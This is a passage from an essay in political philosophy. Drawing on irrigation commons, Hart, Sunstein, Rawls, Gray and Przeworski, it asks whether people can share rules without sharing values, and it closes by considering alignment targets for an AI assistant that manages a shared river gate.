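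This makes it harder to use the commons as a model of coexistence on thin terms alone. The people of Törbel shared a church, a dialect and a history, and their idea of a fair pile of timber was part of that common culture. Farmers from Törbel and Alicante might both condemn a cheat, but that doesn't show that either community could have governed itself using only the principles they shared. Drawing on Walzer's distinction between thick and thin morality, Leibo and colleagues add that people can't tell from inside their own culture which of their principles outsiders share. A Valencian might think it plainly just that water belongs to the land, and learn that this is a local opinion only when he meets someone from Alicante.

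### Keeping the same rule for different reasons

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart did much to develop the case for separating rules from motives. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that every legal system rests on a basic rule that its officials use to identify the law, such as the rule that whatever Parliament enacts is law. Officials have to accept this rule, but their reasons for accepting it can differ.

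In *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, Shapiro explains what Hart meant by accepting a rule. People who accept a rule intend to follow it and criticise others who break it. They don't object when others do the same, and they use words like "ought" and "wrong". Hart thought people could take this attitude out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, unreflecting tradition or a wish to do as others do. Some might even accept a rule they knew was morally objectionable. Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law simply to collect his pay.

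This attitude differs from both holding a value and merely fearing punishment. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only to avoid its penalties, and the calculating farmer on the canal resembles him. A farmer who accepts the rule out of long-term self-interest, however, treats the list of turns as the standard for everybody. He scolds a neighbour who ignores it and admits that the neighbour may scold him. He talks like a principled farmer, though he may feel no guilt about a breach that nobody discovers.

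Some commons gave officials selfish reasons to act fairly. The Philippine societies compensated theirs with the use of plots at the far end of the canal, where water arrives last, so officials had to get water past everyone else's fields to grow their own crops. In Valencia, the chief officer of a canal had to own and farm land along it, and could lose both respect and his job if he handled the water unfairly. With such arrangements, a village can get fair decisions even from an official who cares mainly about his own crop.

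Hart thought a legal system could exist even if many ordinary people were like Holmes's bad man, but not if all the officials were, because its basic rule exists only if somebody treats it as a shared standard. A self-governed commons probably needs wider acceptance than a state does, since its users are also its lawmakers, guards and judges. Hart also thought a system was most stable when people felt morally bound by it, but his condition for its existence is acceptance, which can come from any of the motives he listed.

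In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), Émile Durkheim argued that self-interest alone can't hold a society together. He was criticising the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who expected modern societies to rely increasingly on contracts between people pursuing their own interests. Durkheim answered that contracts themselves depend on rules the parties never negotiated, about who may make a contract, what counts as fraud, and what happens when something unforeseen goes wrong. He added that some bargains are unenforceable, however freely the parties made them. And because interests change, partners bound only by self-interest may soon become enemies.

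The Philippine societies are a good test because many of them began with a contract. Tenants built an irrigation system on a landowner's dry land in return for the use of part of that land. Neither side could have relied on the contract unless both already expected people to honour such bargains, and the contract alone could not create that expectation. Durkheim was right that contracts depend on something the parties have not agreed to by contract.

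Durkheim also thought that the outside support a contract needs is moral, which is harder to show. The landowner wanted irrigated land, the tenants wanted to eat, and each could ruin the other's plans by breaking the bargain. As with the two calculating farmers on the canal, the expectation of retaliation may have been enough to make them keep it. That expectation comes from outside the contract, as Durkheim's argument requires, but it is not a value. His point is stronger for a one-off deal between strangers, who have only the law or their consciences to rely on, though the law may be enough there too. He shows that no set of rules supports itself, but the support can come from common expectations, a court or a common morality, in varying combinations.

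### Defending the same rule from different outlooks

Even people who act on principle may not share the same principles. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this is normal in law, and in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) he called agreement despite such differences an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, some people may want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because they worry about ecological stability, and others because they hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can pass the law without deciding who is right.

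Sunstein distinguished such agreements by how general they are:

- People may agree on a broad principle and disagree about cases. They all think murder is wrong, but they disagree about abortion.
- They may agree on a middling principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the government, but neither on the theory behind it nor on whether it permits affirmative action.
- They may agree on a particular result and a modest reason for it. Drivers can accept that a 60-mile-an-hour limit makes sense and that Jones broke it without having a theory of punishment.

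Sunstein was most interested in agreement on particular results, which judges have to reach quickly and in large numbers, whereas John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" is agreement on more abstract principles. Sunstein quoted Justice Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission had based its work on past practice. Breyer said the commission couldn't work out a rational scale of punishments because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. He invited anyone who doubted this to rank all crimes by how much punishment each deserved and compare lists with friends.

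Törbel's citizens could have supported the limit on cows without agreeing on the reason for it. One might have defended it because it protected the grass, another because it stopped rich men from buying cattle in spring and fattening them on the shared pasture, and another because his grandfather had kept to it.

Sunstein's own defence of these agreements, however, relies partly on a value. He thinks people who live together should respect one another, which includes not needlessly attacking each other's deepest commitments. His other reasons are practical. Judges have many cases, little time and colleagues who would never agree on a grand theory. A judge who cared nothing for respect could still decide, for these practical reasons, to settle the case without addressing the philosophical questions.

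A harder problem comes up when a rule doesn't settle the case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart observed that a rule against vehicles in a park clearly keeps out cars, but it may be unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. He thought words have a core of settled meaning, and that judges must look beyond it in doubtful cases. Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was independent of purpose. In his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined patriots who wanted to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, yet most people would want to know what the rule was for before they banned it.

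Even if only Hart's more modest claim is true, farmers on a canal can disagree about how to apply a rule they all accept, such as Valencia's rule that the neediest crops get water first. Suppose a drought leaves enough water for only a third of the crops that will otherwise die. One farmer has an orchard that took ten years to grow, another has the vegetables his family will eat this winter, and a third has onions that would sell for more than the vegetables and this year's fruit together. All three crops need water equally badly. A farmer who supported the rule because it prevented hunger will want to save the vegetables, while one who supported it because it preserved the district's income may choose the onions or the orchard. They had no reason to discover this disagreement in milder droughts, when there was enough water to save all the neediest crops.

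People can agree on a rule for different reasons only as long as those reasons lead to the same decision. Sunstein describes a version of this in government. Legislators who can't agree on how strict a regulation should be require it to be "feasible" or "reasonable", which leaves the dispute to officials who had no part in the agreement and must later decide what the word means.

Valencia's farmers handled drought in a similar way. At first they shortened their own turns by watering only the neediest crops. As the drought continued, the canal's chief officer and his staff increasingly decided how long each farmer could have the water, and the weekly water court could review their decisions. Farmers who disagreed about which crop mattered most could still agree on who would decide, and if they did, that agreement got them through the drought.

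### Disagreement about who decides

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people disagree about justice and rights as seriously as they do about religion or the good life, and that they also disagree about how to settle such disagreements. Some think a majority should decide, for example, while others think judges should be able to overrule it. He therefore denied that people who disagree about everything else can rely on agreeing about procedures. People can't resolve a dispute about voting by taking a vote unless they already accept voting as the way to resolve it.

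The commons differed in their voting rules as much as in their water rules. In Alicante, a farmer needed 1.2 hectares of land to vote for the executive commission, 1.8 to vote in the general assembly and 3.6 to serve on the commission. Sixty-three percent of the farms had less than one hectare, so most were too small to give their owners a vote. A Philippine society gave one vote to each membership share. Some Japanese villages based political rights on farming land, others on owning it or on paying taxes. Swiss villages that required unanimity to change their institutions adapted more slowly to rising labour costs than villages where fewer people had to consent.

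These communities had no common idea of "fair process", if that means a particular way of making decisions. This counts against the objection as a claim about commons in general, because fair process is one of the values they are supposed to share. It also counts against the hope of avoiding disagreement about values by agreeing on a neutral procedure. A small farmer in Alicante who thought that every irrigator should have a vote disagreed with the assembly about equality, and the assembly's procedure was already based on one side's view.

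Waldron thought politics begins when people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. They have to use some procedure, and they can keep using it while they argue about whether it is the right one. He defended majority voting because it respects people by giving each person's opinion equal weight. That defence rests on a value, but a person can follow the procedure without accepting the defence. Many people who dislike an electoral system still vote in it and obey the winners.

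A group can also agree on rules without asking everyone the rules affect. In *Participatory Exclusions, Community Forestry, and Gender*, the economist Bina Agarwal (2001) studied community forestry groups in India and Nepal, which others had praised as examples of participation. Many groups admitted one person from each household, usually a man. Women often made up less than a tenth of the members and had even less influence on the committees that made the rules. Yet it was mostly women who gathered firewood and fodder, so when a group closed its forest to let the trees recover, they had to walk further for fuel, do without it or break the rule.

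Some Indian states opened the groups to a man and a woman from each household, or to all adults, but this helped less than one might expect. Meetings often took place when women were busy, and custom discouraged them from speaking in front of senior men. Agarwal therefore distinguished several levels of participation, from being on the membership list to influencing decisions. Excluding women also harmed the forests. Committees of men made rules without asking the women, who knew most about gathering fuel, and then struggled to enforce them. In some villages women organised their own patrols because they thought the men's were ineffective.

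Her findings affect both sides of the argument. A closure rule can appear to have a whole village's agreement, whatever the villagers' values, because those who would have opposed it weren't at the meeting. The same evidence should also prompt caution about the harmony that observers report in old commons. In traditional Japanese villages, heads of households made up the assembly, so a researcher who read its records would learn little about what anyone else in those households thought was fair. Some apparent agreement on values may be agreement only among those who could vote.

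### Hearing the other side

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire (1996) took a position between the two camps in *Justice Is Conflict*. He accepted that people will never agree about the good, or about how to distribute property and punishment, and that individuals will never be at peace within themselves. But he argued that nearly every society needs a few institutions in which people weigh opposing arguments: some kind of court to settle disputes, a council to debate choices such as war or peace, and an inquiry to find out who was responsible for a disaster. Hearing both sides makes them fair. Hart had pointed out to him the importance of the lawyers' maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side".

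In Hampshire's view, everything more specific is a product of history. Reason doesn't require a court to have a jury or an assembly to vote by show of hands. His simplest example is a duel. Two men who detest each other, and share no idea of the good life, can fight a fair duel because both keep to its procedure and neither has an improper advantage. Someone who sets an ambush doesn't pretend to fight fairly. A duel is only partly like a court, since neither man has to listen to the other, but it shows that two people can tell a fair fight from an unfair one while agreeing on very little else.

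Hampshire's minimum avoids one of Walzer's criticisms of procedural theories. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a procedure of open-ended discussion among free and equal speakers, and Walzer objected that requiring such speakers already assumes a good deal of democratic morality. A medieval farmer could accept that a judge should hear both parties without believing that the two were equals. Alicante's small farmers had no vote in the assembly, but they might still have had a hearing in a dispute over a stolen turn.

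The commons give his view some support. Valencia's water court could settle disputes without a common theory of justice, and the city of Hawthorne obeyed the West Basin ruling it had fought. People acted on that decision even though the hearing hadn't produced agreement about who deserved the water.

Hampshire thought hearing both sides was itself a value rather than a neutral procedure. He called procedural fairness "an invariable value, a constant in human nature", and considered an unjust procedure unjust everywhere, whatever anyone's idea of the good. This is awkward for Leibo and colleagues, who cite both him and Ostrom for their claim that practical mechanisms hold people together, because in his view those mechanisms include a value that nearly everyone already holds. Their claim could still be true, since people can share this one value and remain opposed on almost everything else,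 as Hampshire thought they did. But it depends on the concession Leibo and colleagues make about widely held procedural norms.

Hampshire's evidence, however, is stronger for the claim that societies practise hearing both sides than for the claim that they value it. He observed that competing groups can either dominate one another by force or argue their case in an institution. A chieftain who can't be sure of winning a fight has a strong reason to hear both sides, and so does one who wants his subjects to stop feuding. Such an obviously useful practice would probably be nearly universal whether or not people cared about it for its own sake. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?* discusses the related question of how to justify the practice in conflicts over values. One possible justification is that all parties are entitled to an equal chance to speak, but many societies that held hearings would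 have rejected that.

The principle also leaves open who counts as a side. The forest groups that Agarwal studied could have heard every member's complaint and still not have heard from the women who gathered the wood. People have to decide who has a right to speak before they can hold a fair hearing, and Törbel, Alicante and the Japanese villages all followed local custom in deciding this.

Separability in motive holds up best against these arguments. People on one canal can keep the same rule, and even enforce it as officials, out of fairness, self-interest, habit or a wish to fit in. The conclusion of Step 3 therefore doesn't follow, even if it is true of Törbel. Separability in content holds for rules as concrete as a timetable, though a timetable may still favour one idea of fairness over another. Separability in justification holds until a case comes up that the rule doesn't settle.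 People who disagree about the rule's purpose then need somebody whose decision they will all accept, though perhaps for different reasons.

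## Whether coexistence without shared values lasts

Even if people can agree on rules without agreeing on values, an objector can still say that such agreements don't last, because one side will break them once it is strong enough. People can settle a quarrel over water for reasons unrelated to fairness, and their children can be fighting over it again twenty years later. On this view, only an agreement that people value will survive a shift in power.

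### Rawls and the shift in power

The American philosopher John Rawls made the best-known argument for this view, though he was writing about constitutional democracies and not about villages. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argued in roughly five steps:

1. In a free society, people will always hold opposed religious, philosophical and moral outlooks.
2. Only an oppressive state could make everyone adopt the same one, so a free society can't rest on a single outlook.
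3. An agreement based only on interests lasts only while the balance of power happens to favour it.
4. People with different outlooks can each support the same principles of justice on moral grounds of their own, and this support doesn't depend on the balance of power.
5. So a free society needs moral agreement about its main institutions if it is to remain stable over generations.

Leibo and colleagues would have little reason to dispute the first two steps. For the third step, Rawls compared an agreement based on interests to a treaty between hostile states. Sensible negotiators draft the terms so that neither state gains by breaking them. Each state then keeps the treaty out of self-interest, which includes protecting its reputation for honouring treaties, but would pursue its aims at the other's expense if circumstances changed. Rawls called such an arrangement a modus vivendi.

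His main example was the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but whichever side became dominant would stop tolerating the other. French history fits this well. The Edict of Nantes gave Protestants limited rights of worship in 1598, when they still had armies and fortified towns. The crown broke their military power in the 1620s, and Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685.

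The fourth step describes what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. He imagined three citizens who all support toleration. The first belongs to a religion which teaches that faith must be free. The second follows Kant or Mill and values people's autonomy or individuality. The third has no complete philosophy, but thinks political values such as fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. If the first citizen's religion gained a large majority, its members would still tolerate everyone else, because they never did so out of weakness.

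Rawls's argument does not require every citizen to think like this. He accepted that some might keep the terms only out of prudence, and thought they would do little harm as long as they were few and likely to stay few. He also did not expect people to agree about God or how to live. Even if his argument succeeds, it supports the objector on only one kind of shared value, a commitment to just institutions.

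Young, in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*, finds a weakness in the fourth step. Believers may sincerely value toleration but care more about saving souls. If they come to power and think that banning a heresy would save many souls, their support for toleration will restrain them only if it is at least as strong as their reason for the ban. Similarly, the farmer who loses half a unit of grain to guilt cares about fairness but still cheats. Rawls admitted that such conflicts could arise but thought they would rarely lead people to withdraw their support. So a shared value doesn't guarantee stability either, and how much it helps depends on what else people care about.

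### From truce to conviction

Rawls also had to explain how people would come to share a commitment to just institutions, since Catholics and Protestants first tolerated each other only because they were tired of killing each other. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he described three stages:

- Modus vivendi: people reluctantly accept liberal principles because the alternative is endless civil war.
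- Constitutional consensus: they accept democratic procedures and some political rights, such as voting and political speech, as a matter of principle. They have no common idea of justice behind these rights and disagree about what they imply.
- Overlapping consensus: they share a fuller conception of justice, which also covers matters such as freedom of conscience and fair opportunity, and each supports it from within his own outlook.

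Rawls thought people can leave the first stage because most of them hold their religious and moral views loosely. A churchgoer may never have worked out whether toleration follows from his faith, conflicts with it or has nothing to do with it. He becomes attached to toleration as he sees what it does for the country. If he later discovers a conflict, he may revise his theology rather than give up toleration.

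Liberal institutions encourage this attachment by putting basic rights beyond the reach of ordinary politics, so that losing an election is less frightening. They also rely on common sense and uncontroversial science, which people of any faith can check for themselves, and they reward people who compromise. Rawls assumed that people are conditional cooperators, willing to do their part in fair arrangements when they are reasonably sure that others will do theirs, and that their trust grows as the arrangements succeed.

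A group reaches the third stage by arguing within the procedures. A party that wants votes from people of another faith has to give reasons that they can accept. Judges who interpret a constitution need some idea of what its rights are for. Procedures alone also don't settle what people owe to the poor or to religious minorities, so a group that must keep deciding such questions will look for broader principles.

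Rawls offered this as a conjecture. Rustagi's Swiss study is probably the closest to a test of its first part. It found that people from places with centuries of self-government were more willing to return a stranger's cooperation. But the conjecture complicates the third step of Rawls's argument. People need generations to become attached to institutions they first accepted out of exhaustion, and until then only the truce holds them together. If a modus vivendi were as fragile as Rawls suggested, few would last long enough to turn into anything better.

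Some arrangements for coexistence without shared values have lasted. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, fixed rights of worship in much of Germany roughly as they had stood in 1624. It also prevented the imperial assembly from settling religious questions by majority vote, so Catholic and Protestant members had to negotiate as two separate bodies. In 1697 the ruler of Saxony, the leading Protestant state, became a Catholic to gain the Polish crown, but Saxony stayed Lutheran. The settlement survived until the Holy Roman Empire dissolved in 1806. Some Germans came to value toleration during that time, so prudence may not fully explain why the settlement lasted, but the negotiators had designed it for people who did not value toleration.

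### Defending the truce

The British philosopher John Gray thinks a modus vivendi is the most that people with deeply different ways of life should seek. *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, Hausheer's review of Gray's *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), quotes him as writing, "We do not need common values in order to live together in peace." Gray thinks they need common institutions instead. He argues that people disagree about justice as much as about the good life, so Rawls can't assume that everyone will converge on justice. Gray would judge a government by how well it helps people negotiate such conflicts, and he thinks almost every way of life has some interest in peace.

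Gray also disagrees with Rawls about what makes a settlement last. Rawls wanted to fix basic rights permanently, because people who keep them open to bargaining may be waiting for a chance to take them away. Gray, quoted in Noema's *What Comes After Liberalism*, replies that treating a dispute such as abortion as a matter of rights only politicises the courts. He prefers a compromise that legislators can renegotiate and that may vary by place. American experience gives him some support, since the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022, with the country still divided. But a minority may reasonably fear a settlement that the majority can reopen at any time.

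Hausheer doubts that people could even begin to build common institutions without some common values, and points out that a warrior class might prefer dominating others, or dying in the attempt, to living in peace with them. Gray's answer to such cases is awkward because it appeals to universal human values to set limits on acceptable truces, as Alessandro Ferrara notes in Biblioteca della libertà's *Deep Disagreement and Political Legitimacy* (2018). Ferrara compares him to a pacifist who allows war in self-defence and so already has a theory of just war. If Gray needs universal values to rule out a vicious peace, he can't say that common institutions are enough. He could still say that they are enough to keep the peace, which is all that the objector's claim about stability concerns.

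John Horton, another British theorist, avoids some of these problems by defining a modus vivendi more broadly than Rawls did. His essay in Biblioteca della libertà describes it as an arrangement that is nobody's first choice but that all sides can live with, for almost any mixture of reasons, including self-interest, habit and moral principles. Direct threats don't count, because a peace that one group imposes by terror is oppression. Horton judges whether people accept the arrangement partly by what they do. Someone who votes, uses the courts and takes the benefits is a party to it, whatever he says. By this standard, Hawthorne probably belonged to a modus vivendi, since it denounced the West Basin settlement but obeyed it after losing in court.

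Rawls contrasted people who keep terms only from interest with people who keep them on moral grounds. Horton's definition shows that he left out the most common case, people who have both kinds of reason. If a shift in power removes their interest, they may still have some moral reason to keep the terms, and if their principles change, they may still find peace convenient. Horton doesn't promise that these reasons will be enough. He says that whether a modus vivendi is possible always depends on circumstances, and that there may be none where people are unwilling to live with those who disagree with them.

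The philosopher David McCabe defends liberal government as a modus vivendi. He thinks people can support liberal institutions for different reasons, without any one reason they all share. But he assumes that everyone accepts, at least minimally, that each person's interests matter equally. Valentina Gentile objects in *Biblioteca della libertà* that this assumption is unrealistic and that McCabe doesn't explain why people with no commitment to liberalism should support liberal institutions. In *The limits of modus vivendi liberalism* (2010), McCabe concedes that the theory is "not entirely satisfying", partly because people want a solution to moral conflict that everyone could accept wholeheartedly.

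The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe expects disagreement to last, but her account of democracy still requires a shared value. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she argued that conflict is permanent, that every political settlement excludes somebody, and that politicians who pretend otherwise drive the losers towards extremists. She also distinguished adversaries, who share an allegiance to liberty and equality but fight over what they mean, from enemies, who lack that common ground. The shared allegiance is thin, since two people can be loyal to equality and want opposite things from it.

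### Constitutions that people keep because breaking them would not pay

Some political scientists think a constitution can survive without any such allegiance if the people who could overthrow it expect to lose by trying. Adam Przeworski developed this idea in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), where he asked why parties that lose elections accept the result. He answered that they might win the next election, and that a rebellion might fail.

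Suppose holding office is worth 10 units per term and being in opposition is worth 4. A party that has just lost expects an even chance of winning next time. If it accepts defeat, it gets 4 now and an average of 7 next term, for a total of 11. If it rebels and wins, it holds office for both terms and gets 20. If it rebels and fails, it gets nothing. It will therefore rebel only if its chance of success is above 55 percent.

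Now suppose the constitution protects the losers' property, newspapers and churches, so that opposition is worth 8. Accepting defeat is then worth 8 now and an average of 9 next term, or 17 in all, and rebellion is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 85 percent. The party can grow much stronger before it has a reason to break the rules. Rawls's third step is too pessimistic about such cases, because a well-designed constitution can survive many shifts in power among people who care only about their own interests.

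But it can't survive every shift. A party certain to win a rebellion would get 20 instead of 17, and would hold back only if its concern for the constitution or fear of blame outweighed the 3-unit gain. Rawls had this case in mind, and here the objector is right that something other than an interest in holding office has to restrain the stronger side.

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Przeworski later explained this partly by arguing that losing matters less in a rich country, where people in opposition still live comfortably. In the example, that would make opposition worth 8 instead of 4. But the same pattern would appear if people in richer countries cared more about democracy for its own sake, so the finding doesn't show whether these democracies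 lasted because of prudence or values.

Barry Weingast asked a related question in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997): what stops a ruler from abusing his subjects? In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups and falls if both resist him. Suppose the groups are Catholics and Protestants, and the ruler seizes Protestant property worth 3 units. Resisting would cost each group 1 unit. Catholics who care only about themselves have no reason to resist if they consider only this year. But they gain by joining in if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that helping now will save them from a similar loss later.

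The two groups also have to agree on what counts as abuse, or each may wait for the other to act. Weingast thought a constitution could help by stating the limits publicly. In his main example, England's Whigs and Tories were rivals until James II turned on the Tories, who had supported him. The two parties then joined to remove him in 1688 and listed what future monarchs must not do. They had to agree on the list and expect each other to defend it, but they didn't have to agree on why each item belonged there.

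If the next ruler is a Catholic who robs only Protestants and shares the proceeds with Catholics, Catholics who resist him give up their share and also take on the burden of resisting. Those who expect their side to stay in power for a long time may see little reason to resist. A constitution of this kind is therefore safest where people belong to several overlapping groups and can't be sure which one will be robbed next.

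### What people say they believe

If lasting democracies depended on shared political values, surveys should find those values in countries where democracy has lasted. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) surveyed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Support for general principles ranged from 94.7 to 98 percent, including for the statements that democracy is the best form of government and that the minority should be free to criticise the majority's decisions.

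The researchers then asked about ten applications of those principles, and agreement fell below 90 percent on every one. People disagreed about whether a Communist could make a speech or take office after winning an election, and whether someone could speak publicly against religion. Nearly everyone had agreed that each citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, but most wanted to let only taxpayers vote on projects that taxes would pay for. The better educated gave the most democratic answers overall, yet 75.8 percent of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5 percent in Tallahassee favored this restriction.

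People's actions also differed from their stated opinions. In Tallahassee, 42 percent said a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, but when a Black candidate had campaigned for the office a few months earlier, white residents had not tried to stop him. Prothro and Grigg concluded that democracy depends more on habit, and on the apathy of people with undemocratic opinions, than on conscious agreement about specific principles. They added that leaders might have turned those opinions into action, as happened in Little Rock, Arkansas, when the city's schools began to desegregate.

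Herbert McClosky found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964), which compared more than 3,000 delegates to the 1956 party conventions with about 1,500 ordinary adults. Some 89 percent of the public believed in free speech for everyone, whatever their views. Yet about half the public also thought a book with wrong political views did not deserve to be published, compared with 18 percent of the delegates. McClosky concluded that the active minority held democratic principles more firmly than the people they represented.

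The British sociologist Michael Mann reviewed surveys from Britain and the United States in *The Social Cohesion of Liberal Democracy* (1970) and argued that these countries had no consensus on values. In his view, people with a share of power need a fairly consistent set of values. Most others go along, in what he called pragmatic acceptance, because they have no consistent alternative and see no realistic way of changing their position. His account supports the claim that people can live together without shared values, but it makes their coexistence look less attractive, since some apparently peaceful disagreement may be resignation.

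Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, questioned whether the surveys by Prothro and Grigg and by McClosky were sound in theory or evidence. Someone who would silence a Communist may still value free speech but fear Communism more. Prothro and Grigg also assumed that the United States was a democracy, at a time when officials in much of the South kept most Black citizens from voting. A political system can look stable without agreement because it excludes many of the people who would object to it.

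Recent studies have found a similar gap between principle and practice. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries, a median of 77 percent called representative democracy a good way to govern, but a median of 58 percent said the same about letting experts decide instead of elected officials. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Graham and Svolik had Americans choose between imaginary candidates. Candidates who took an undemocratic position, such as support for ignoring rulings by judges from the other party, lost only about a tenth of their votes on average. Voters with strong political preferences were especially reluctant to desert their own side, even though Weingast's constitution requires them to do so.

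On this evidence, the established democracies have at most reached Rawls's second stage. Their citizens agree on some principles and argue about what the principles imply, and Ferrara notes that Rawls meant the overlapping consensus as an ideal to work towards. The surveys therefore suggest that a democracy can last without a fully shared conception of justice. They don't show that it could last without agreement on abstract principles, because that agreement was present in every case, a point Prothro and Grigg also made.

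### Many communities under one framework

Rawls and his critics mostly discuss citizens of a single state. Leibo and colleagues' patchwork of communities, each with its own rules, is closer to what political scientists call polycentric governance, where many overlapping centres hold partial authority under a common framework of rules. Aligica and Tarko's *Polycentricity* (2012) traces the idea from Michael Polanyi to Elinor and Vincent Ostrom.

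Polanyi took science as his model. Nobody assigns scientists their problems or orders them to accept a theory, but their work accumulates because they share an ideal, the search for objective truth. This ideal is too abstract for any authority to enforce, since nobody knows the truth in advance. Scientists approach it by trial and error, each responding to what others have found. He thought law, art and religion were similar, with justice as the ideal of law.

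This looks like good evidence for the objector, but Polanyi also used the market as an example. Aligica and Tarko suggest that a market has an ideal "in some sense", namely the best possible distribution of goods. Traders don't need to care about that ideal, or even know of it, because they respond to prices. The difference seems to be that scientists produce something together, so they need a common standard for deciding whose result counts. A baker and a customer only have to agree on the price of a loaf and expect each other to honour the deal.

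Communities that share a river or a country are in between. They don't have to produce a common body of knowledge, but they have to make some decisions together. In *Co-Production, Polycentricity, and Value Heterogeneity*, Aligica and Tarko (2013) argue that the Ostroms' polycentric arrangements can be a solution where people's values differ so much that collective choice becomes difficult.

An example shows how this could work. Suppose three villages, one Muslim, one Jewish and one Christian, get water from the same canal and have to choose a day each week on which nobody irrigates. They rank the days like this:

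| Village | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
| Jewish | Saturday | Sunday | Friday |
| Christian | Sunday | Friday | Saturday |

Two of the three villages prefer Friday to Saturday, two prefer Saturday to Sunday, and two prefer Sunday to Friday. Whichever single day they choose, a majority would rather have another. But if each village controls its own side canal, it can close its gates on its own holy day, and nobody has to compare the three religions. The villages still have to decide together when to close the main canal for repairs, but that is a smaller question, and they could take turns.

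The Ostroms studied a milder version of this in American cities, where reformers wanted to merge many small governments into a few large ones. Their research on policing found that areas with a mix of small, medium and large departments generally did better than cities with only one or two large ones. They also proposed that people who want similar services tend to live near each other. If so, local government works partly by letting each neighbourhood act on the agreement it already has. That leaves fewer questions on which everyone must agree, but it doesn't help people settle them.

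A framework for many communities therefore has requirements of its own. Aligica and Tarko list conditions that Vincent Ostrom thought a polycentric order needed to organise itself. People must be free to enter and leave, and to set up new decision-making centres. They must have reasons to enforce the general rules. They need an agreed way of changing those rules, and enough understanding of how rules work to know which ones to change.

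Most of this is agreement about procedures and facts, which people can accept for different reasons. The three villages have to recognise the same list of who decides what and the same way of amending it, but one may do so out of principle and another because it wants to be left alone. Vincent Ostrom described the common ground as mainly intellectual. *The Two Social Philosophies of Ostroms' Institutionalism* (Aligica and Boettke, 2010) quotes his remark that people create their social realities "by reference to some shared community of understanding". Two generals who both understand the terms of a ceasefire have a shared understanding in this sense.

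The Ostroms did not think understanding was enough, however. According to Aligica and Tarko, their study of the American constitution led them to count fundamental political values among the things a polycentric system depends on, and whether a significant number of people share or aspire to those values is critical to how the system works. This requirement is weaker than Polanyi's, since a significant number need not be everyone. But the Ostroms can't be cited for the view that a framework of rules works without any shared values.

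A village may regard abandoning its religion as the worst thing a person can do, yet the framework requires it to let members leave. If the village accepts this rule only in order to run its own schools and courts, it has just a modus vivendi with the others on this point. It then has a reason to break the rule whenever it thinks no one will notice. The person it prevents from leaving may be unable to complain, so someone outside the village has to care enough about that person to act.

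The framework is also vulnerable to its largest member. Smaller communities can protect themselves with voting rules, as West Basin's water users did in their joint agency with Central Basin, or by promising to help each other, as in Weingast's model. These protections work while the largest community needs the others' consent or fears their resistance. If it grows strong enough to rewrite the rules alone, the smaller communities' safety depends on whether it values leaving them in peace.

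## What an AI system could be built to follow

Suppose two irrigation communities share a river, and a gate on the upper community's land splits the water between them. Both use the same AI assistant, which keeps the water accounts, answers farmers' questions and sets the gate. In a dry month the river supplies 900 units. The upper community divides water by land, as Valencia's farmers did, and the lower community divides it by work, as the Philippine irrigation societies did. Each thinks its own rule should apply to the river.

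| Idea of a fair share | Upper community | Lower community |
|---|---|---|
| By land (600 and 300 hectares) | 600 | 300 |
| By work (1,000 and 2,000 days of upkeep) | 300 | 600 |
| Equal shares for each household (200 and 250 households) | 400 | 500 |

A fishing village at the river's mouth needs some water to reach the sea. It belongs to neither community and doesn't use the assistant.

How the assistant sets the gate depends on its alignment target, which is what its developer builds it to follow. The target could be each community's norms, a few procedures that both communities accept, or values the developer has written down.

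### The norms of each community

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should aim to behave appropriately for their setting. It defines a behaviour as normative when a widespread custom of approval and disapproval encourages it. People can state some norms as rules, such as laws, but nobody can state exactly how close to stand to someone in conversation, even though people agree on who is standing too close. The definition requires people to react to a breach but not to feel guilty about their own, so a machine could in principle learn a norm from people's reactions alone.

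They think language models have made this approach more practical. In 2016, safety researchers worried that a cleaning robot might throw away a phone as readily as a sweet wrapper, because nobody could write down all the common sense it needed. A language model can already infer that the phone probably belongs to somebody, and its user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

In their 2025 essay, Leibo and colleagues turn the idea into four design principles:

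1. Contextual grounding. The system gets information about its surroundings, such as people's roles, local customs and holidays.
2. Community customization. Communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
3. Continual adaptation. The system keeps learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
4. Polycentric governance. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have a defined part in deciding what is appropriate.

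Many such systems could start from a single general-purpose model. The company that provides it would maintain basic safety limits, or guardrails, and other developers would adapt the rest. A mildly offensive joke might then be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support one. Leibo and colleagues argue that a model without information about where it is being used has to be bland everywhere, because its designers must allow for the least forgiving setting.

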